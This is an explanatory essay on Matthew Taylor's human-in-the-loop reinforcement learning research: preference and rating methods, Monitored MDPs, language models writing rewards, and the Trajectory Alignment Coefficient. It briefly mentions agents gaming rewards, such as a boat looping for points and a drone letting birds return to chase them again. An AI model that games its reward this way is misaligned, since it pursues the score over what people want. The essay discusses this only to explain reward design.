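Such methods can need thousands of comparisons, and many early ones are wasted on clips in which the agent does nothing useful. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training the reward model to recognise bad behaviour before asking people for comparisons. They collected 50,000 steps of random behaviour, gave every step the lowest possible reward and used them to train the model. They also let the agent learn from this data and practise briefly, so that people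 would see new behaviour when the comparisons began.

Many of these labels are slightly wrong, because even random behaviour sometimes earns a little reward. Muslimani and Taylor found that the error was small when the behaviour was poor. The true reward is unknown, so the method has no way to measure how poor the behaviour was, and someone has to judge whether the data is bad enough.

They added the method to four preference-based algorithms and tested each on nine simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk and opening a drawer. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, and each algorithm received the same number with and without the method. The method significantly improved performance in 23 of the 36 experiments and did not significantly worsen it in any. In a separate test with numerical scores, an agent using the method performed almost as well as one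 that had the true reward function, with as few as 60 scores.

Muslimani and Taylor also tested the method with 16 people, on two easy tasks that needed 40 and 48 comparisons. Each task took a participant 1 to 1.5 hours. The method beat the standard algorithm on both tasks, in either learning speed or final performance. Twelve of the participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The researchers found no significant differences between groups such as experts and non-experts, but with so few people they could have detected only large ones. Of 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed, fewer than half included tests of the algorithms on people other than the authors.

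A comparison also leaves out information. Someone comparing two terrible clips can call them equal but cannot say that both are terrible. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings instead, such as bad, neutral or good. Its method, R4, takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by estimated total reward and compares these ranks with the ratings. If a person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this error. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they don't show how a small adjustment would affect the error. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks that change gradually.

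An earlier rating method pushed all the clips in a category towards the same total reward. R4 only requires better-rated clips to have higher totals. Kharyal and colleagues proved that the reward functions with the lowest possible error are exactly those that rank the categories in the same order as the person. The proof assumes that people rate without mistakes. Many reward functions may meet the condition, and the proof does not identify which of them the person has in mind.

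With simulated feedback on six robot tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods on three tasks and reached a higher final performance on four tasks. Three of the other methods used comparisons. The researchers counted one comparison as equal to one rating, though a comparison requires watching two clips.

Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two tasks. They used from 4 to 12 categories and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, so their ratings did not fit the proof's assumption very well. R4 still beat the earlier rating method on both tasks. The participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none gave comparisons, so the study cannot show that ratings are easier or teach better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that comparisons have not consistently beaten numerical scores. In earlier experiments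 on Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### When the teacher is away

People also stop watching the agent at times, but an ordinary MDP assumes that the agent sees its reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues including Taylor, removes this assumption. A Monitored MDP adds a monitor, such as a person or a sensor, which either shows the agent its true reward or shows nothing. The monitor has its own states and actions and can penalize the agent for being watched. The agent aims to maximize its total reward, including the part it cannot see.

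*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a simple example. An agent in a corridor can press a button to see its rewards, but it loses points while monitoring is on. Once it has learned that the reward is at the right-hand end, it should go there with monitoring off, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero would have no reason to go there.

An agent may never be able to see some rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with three choices. It knows that one leads to gold and another to a snake. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Their algorithm assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, so it takes the gold. This avoids hidden dangers but gives up the treasure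 if it is there.

If the agent assumed the worst from the start, it might never look for rewards it could see with some effort. The algorithm therefore spends some episodes trying to observe new rewards and the rest using what it knows. It beat the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 small test tasks and matched it on the other five. In another test, some squares carried a hidden penalty of 10 points, and the earlier algorithm kept crossing them because it never saw the penalty. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5% of the time.

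The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, which restricts it to tasks whose states fit in a small table. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls this restriction a significant limitation for real tasks.

No people took part in the experiments by Kazemipour and colleagues. Their framework assumes that a supervisor who leaves would have kept giving the same rewards. The people who trained the virtual dog did not fit this assumption, because their feedback on the same step depended on what the dog had done before.

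## The case that reinforcement learning depends on people, and Taylor's public views

Human teaching can speed up learning, but Taylor argues that RL depends on people even when nobody teaches the agent. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes RL as a loop between an agent and its environment. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) objected that this description leaves out the people who set up the loop. By then he had worked in a bank's research lab and joined a software company. He started from the practical concern that RL had done well on benchmarks, but few organizations had used it successfully for real work.

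### Five stages of a project

Taylor divided an RL project into five stages and argued that people make essential decisions in each. For example, suppose a vineyard owner wants a drone to learn to scare birds.

Someone first has to recognize that RL might solve the problem. That takes technical judgement about whether the task can be written as an MDP and whether a simulator exists. It also takes business judgement about, for example, whether a trained drone would beat the current method by enough to repay its cost. Taylor wrote in 2023 that agents "can not perform any of these kinds of analyses".

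Next, somebody has to write the MDP. If the drone's actions are the speeds of its motors, it must learn to fly before it can learn anything about birds. If its only actions are "patrol" and "land", it can never learn to cut off a flock. The reward is even harder to design. If the drone gets a point for every bird that leaves, it could earn more by letting birds return and chasing them off again.

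Setting up the learning also involves choices such as the algorithm, the computing budget and how realistic a simulator to build. Software can make some of these choices by trying many settings, but every trial uses data or simulator time. Taylor put human teaching beside this stage and numbered it 3′ because it helps learning but is not necessary.

Someone must then decide whether to deploy the trained drone. A high score is not enough, since agents have earned high rewards by riding a bicycle in circles or steering a boat around a loop instead of completing the task. The last stage is maintenance. If the birds get used to the drone, or the owner starts to care more about noise, someone must decide whether to retrain the drone or rewrite the reward. Taylor said less about this stage because so few companies had reached it.

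He limited the argument with four assumptions. He considered only real-world applications, not games. He assumed that people with various skills are willing and able to help, even if they make mistakes. He also considered only one agent at a time and left out help from other agents. The last assumption matters more now than it did in 2023, because language models can give much of the help that Taylor had in mind.

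The paper presents an argument without experiments, and one could object that it proves too little, since a dishwasher also needs someone to buy, load and repair it, but nobody calls it a human-in-the-loop machine. Taylor conceded that some readers would find his research questions "obvious" and replied that researchers still neglected them, because they usually start from an MDP that someone else has written. I think his boat example offers a better reply. Loading a dishwasher badly doesn't change its task, but an agent with a badly chosen reward learns to do something else well.

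### Where the reward comes from

Taylor used part of the paper to criticize *Reward Is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that maximizing reward could produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. He agreed that agents can learn many tasks from reward, but objected that the reward needs a source, which at the time was a person.

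The two positions are compatible because Silver and his co-authors asked what an agent could learn once it has a reward, while Taylor asked who supplies the reward. Even if almost any reward would eventually produce an intelligent agent, the vineyard owner needs a reward that teaches the agent to protect grapes.

Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind also sees RL as dependent on people, but treats this as a flaw to fix. Mathewson argues that RL will not work in the real world if somebody must define a reward function before an agent can enter each new environment. Sutton also wants agents to need people less. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us".

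### Involved now, or always necessary?

The title of Taylor's paper says that RL "requires" people, but most of his evidence supports the weaker claim that people were involved in every stage of RL projects in 2023. To show that people must be involved, he would need to explain why no future program could make their decisions, and he did not. He accepted that agents might someday go out into the world and learn tasks on their own, and predicted only that full autonomy was unlikely in the near future.

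One version of the stronger claim holds up. Even if software did all the work, success would still depend on what people want. A program that chose the drone's reward by itself could choose wrongly, because the drone succeeds only if it does what the vineyard owner wants. Taylor did not put it this way in 2023, but his later research on reward functions relies on the same idea.

One can also want people involved without thinking they have to be. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and propose that human researchers and AI systems do AI research together, which they expect to be faster and safer. Their proposal would make little sense if AI research always required people. Their case is largely about safety, whereas Taylor's in the 2023 paper is mostly about making RL work.

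### What language models have changed

Read literally, Taylor's statement that agents cannot analyse possible problems is out of date. A language model in 2026 can read a company's documents, pick out decisions that might suit RL, sketch an MDP and estimate the costs. Its analysis may be poor, but Taylor said agents could not do such analysis at all. The statement is still true of the agents Taylor mainly had in mind, such as Q-learning programs, which choose actions within the MDP they are given and cannot propose another.

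Maintenance may also change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). If models did update themselves, it would still be unclear who would check the updates.

The strongest evidence against the 2023 wording comes from a survey that Taylor co-wrote. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that combines RL with language models or with models that also interpret images. It sorts this work by whether the model chooses actions, plans sub-goals or supplies the reward.

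Taylor had said that a human must supply the reward. In a method called Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy with each one, then has the model improve the reward function that produced the best policy. Text2Reward lets people without technical training watch the resulting behaviour and describe what is wrong with it, and the model then revises the code. Schoepp and colleagues concluded that these two methods and a similar third one produced reward functions that matched or surpassed those of human experts.

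Other methods replace the person who judges behaviour. RL-VLM-F shows a model pairs of images and asks which better fits a written description of the task, so preference-based RL doesn't need human comparisons. ELLM goes a little further towards letting an agent find its own problems. A language model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests sub-goals. The agent earns a reward for reaching each one, but only once per episode, so that it keeps trying new things.

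Taylor and his co-authors also suggested that models could act as "virtual oracles" that advise an agent on individual actions, without a human teacher. The advice could be useful even if it was only occasionally right. Torrey and Taylor had studied the same kind of help in 2013, using computer programs as the teachers.

People still have a part in most of this work, though a smaller one. Somebody writes the task description that RL-VLM-F uses, and Eureka needs some measure of success to choose the best policy. Schoepp and colleagues also warned that models may invent facts, leave out critical details or respond very differently to small changes in wording. In one study they cite, a language model worked out that the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move equally often, yet it still favoured rock, which an observant opponent could exploit by playing paper.

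Taylor also co-authored a survey and position paper on human-in-the-loop RL with Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues (2024), which appeared between his 2023 paper and the survey of language models.

### Measuring whether a reward function is right

Somebody needs to check that a reward function expresses what people want, whoever writes it. The usual check is to train an agent and watch what it does, but this takes a lot of computing and can lead designers to adjust the reward until it suits one algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which Taylor co-wrote, proposed a check that needs no training. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and a formula measures how far that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same examples by the total reward the function assigns them.

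Consider the cleaning robot again, with a faulty reward function that gives it a point for every move to a new square. It starts on square 1, and a person ranks three runs:

| Run | What the robot does | Person's rank | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Goes straight to the charger | 1 | 3 |
| B | Paces up and down, then docks after 9 moves | 2 | 9 |
| C | Stays where it is | 3 | 0 |

The person ranks A over B over C, while the reward function ranks B over A over C. They disagree about A and B but agree that both are better than C. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is a standard rank correlation:

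σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Here P = 2, Q = 1 and there are no ties, so the score is (2 − 1) / √(3 × 3) = 1/3. Scores range from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

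If the designer now gives 10 points for docking and nothing for moving, runs A and B tie at 10 and C still gets 0. The score rises to 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. It falls short of 1 because the person prefers the quicker of the two tied runs and the new reward function does not distinguish them.

A reward function can score fairly high and still have a serious fault. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A way of driving that crashes one time in ten has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking and the reward function's agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of 0.67, but they disagree on whether to accept a 10% risk of a crash. The formula counts every pair equally,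 regardless of how serious the consequences are. Changing the crash penalty to −100 would lower the risky option's expected reward to −1 and bring the score to 1.

Some changes to the rewards, such as doubling all of them, also leave the ranking and the score unchanged. Potential-based shaping, a common way of speeding up learning, can be another such change. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), perhaps higher near the charger, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Over an endless run, these additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If every run starts in the same state, each total changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. With different starting states, shaping can reverse the ranking, so the score may change.

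In the user study, 11 people with RL experience worked with a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. The agent cannot eat while thirsty, which makes the reward surprisingly hard to get right. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Each participant worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with their alignment scores added, and with both the scores and a chart comparing the rankings.

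| Information shown | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 |
| With scores | 93% | 1.96 | 334 |
| With scores and chart | 95% | 1.83 | 393 |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the runs, which somebody would have to do in practice.

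The more serious weakness is that the researchers told participants the ranking came from an expert, when they had generated it from the task's own measure of success, the time spent without hunger. They then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so the scores gave participants a strong hint about the right answer. The study shows that people can use a good ranking once they have it, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works with the hesitant or inconsistent rankings that real experts might give.

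*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Taylor did not co-author, addressed part of this problem. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand, and 11 practitioners then tried to match those preferences by adjusting the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the resulting reward functions landed on the target 63% of the time when the designer had seen alignment scores and 20% when the designer had not. The difference was significant, but the groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

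Designing a reward was still slow, as participants who saw the scores changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the score that a program can use to learn the reward function directly from people's comparisons. People still supply the preferences but no longer have to adjust the weights. On three standard tasks, this approach did as well as or better than the usual method of preference-based RL. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it was better at capturing differences between preferred driving styles.

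### Managers, surgeons and supervision

Taylor has been more optimistic about RL when speaking to businesses. In the 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, he and Kathryn Hume called it "a mature technology" that most companies had been slow to adopt, and saw a possible use wherever a company makes decisions in sequence. Taylor told Amii that April that it could be "a game-changer". Two years later, he wrote that real-world successes were rare and that RL might never reach its potential if researchers kept ignoring people's role in it. These views are compatible if the algorithms were ready before companies knew how to use them. The article's advice is consistent with this explanation, since Taylor and Hume told managers to consider other techniques and work out whether RL was worth the trouble.

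Taylor has used medicine as an example of why AI needs human oversight. "I don't want a fully robotic surgeon now," he said on a podcast in July 2024, according to Amii's *Humans Make AI Better with Matt Taylor* (2024). He wanted a doctor to supervise the AI's decisions and use their experience to catch silly mistakes. By saying "now," he left open the possibility of changing his mind as the technology improves. He added that oversight alone was not enough, and that specialists should work with machine learning researchers from the start of a project, as in his own work on power grids.

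These remarks are about making particular systems safe and useful. They do not cover catastrophic risk, regulation or open letters about AI, and are no basis for guessing his views on those subjects.

A supervising doctor helps only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. The doctor corrects 20 of these but also overrules 30 correct ones, leaving 60 wrong decisions. If the doctor alone would have made 100 mistakes, the partnership makes fewer mistakes than the doctor alone but more than the AI alone.

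Research on real partnerships often finds this pattern. AI help usually improves on what people do alone, but MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* describes a review of more than 100 studies in which combinations did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI. That average covers many kinds of work, so it cannot settle what is best in surgery. Stress tests of human-AI teams in health care and other high-risk settings are more directly relevant. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, experts in these settings often struggle to recover from AI mistakes and even to notice them, which is what Taylor wanted the doctor to do.

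Taylor gives much the same warning in "Human at the Center", a 2025 article he co-wrote for *AI Magazine*. According to the abstract, given in Danniell Hu's *Publications*, human-AI systems often do worse than people or AI alone, both in experiments and in use. Hu, Taylor and their co-authors want designers to consider usability, fairness, trust and people's control over their own decisions while developing the algorithm, and to evaluate the whole system with real users in the setting where they will use it. For the robotic surgeon, that would mean testing whether doctors catch its mistakes as well as how often it makes them.
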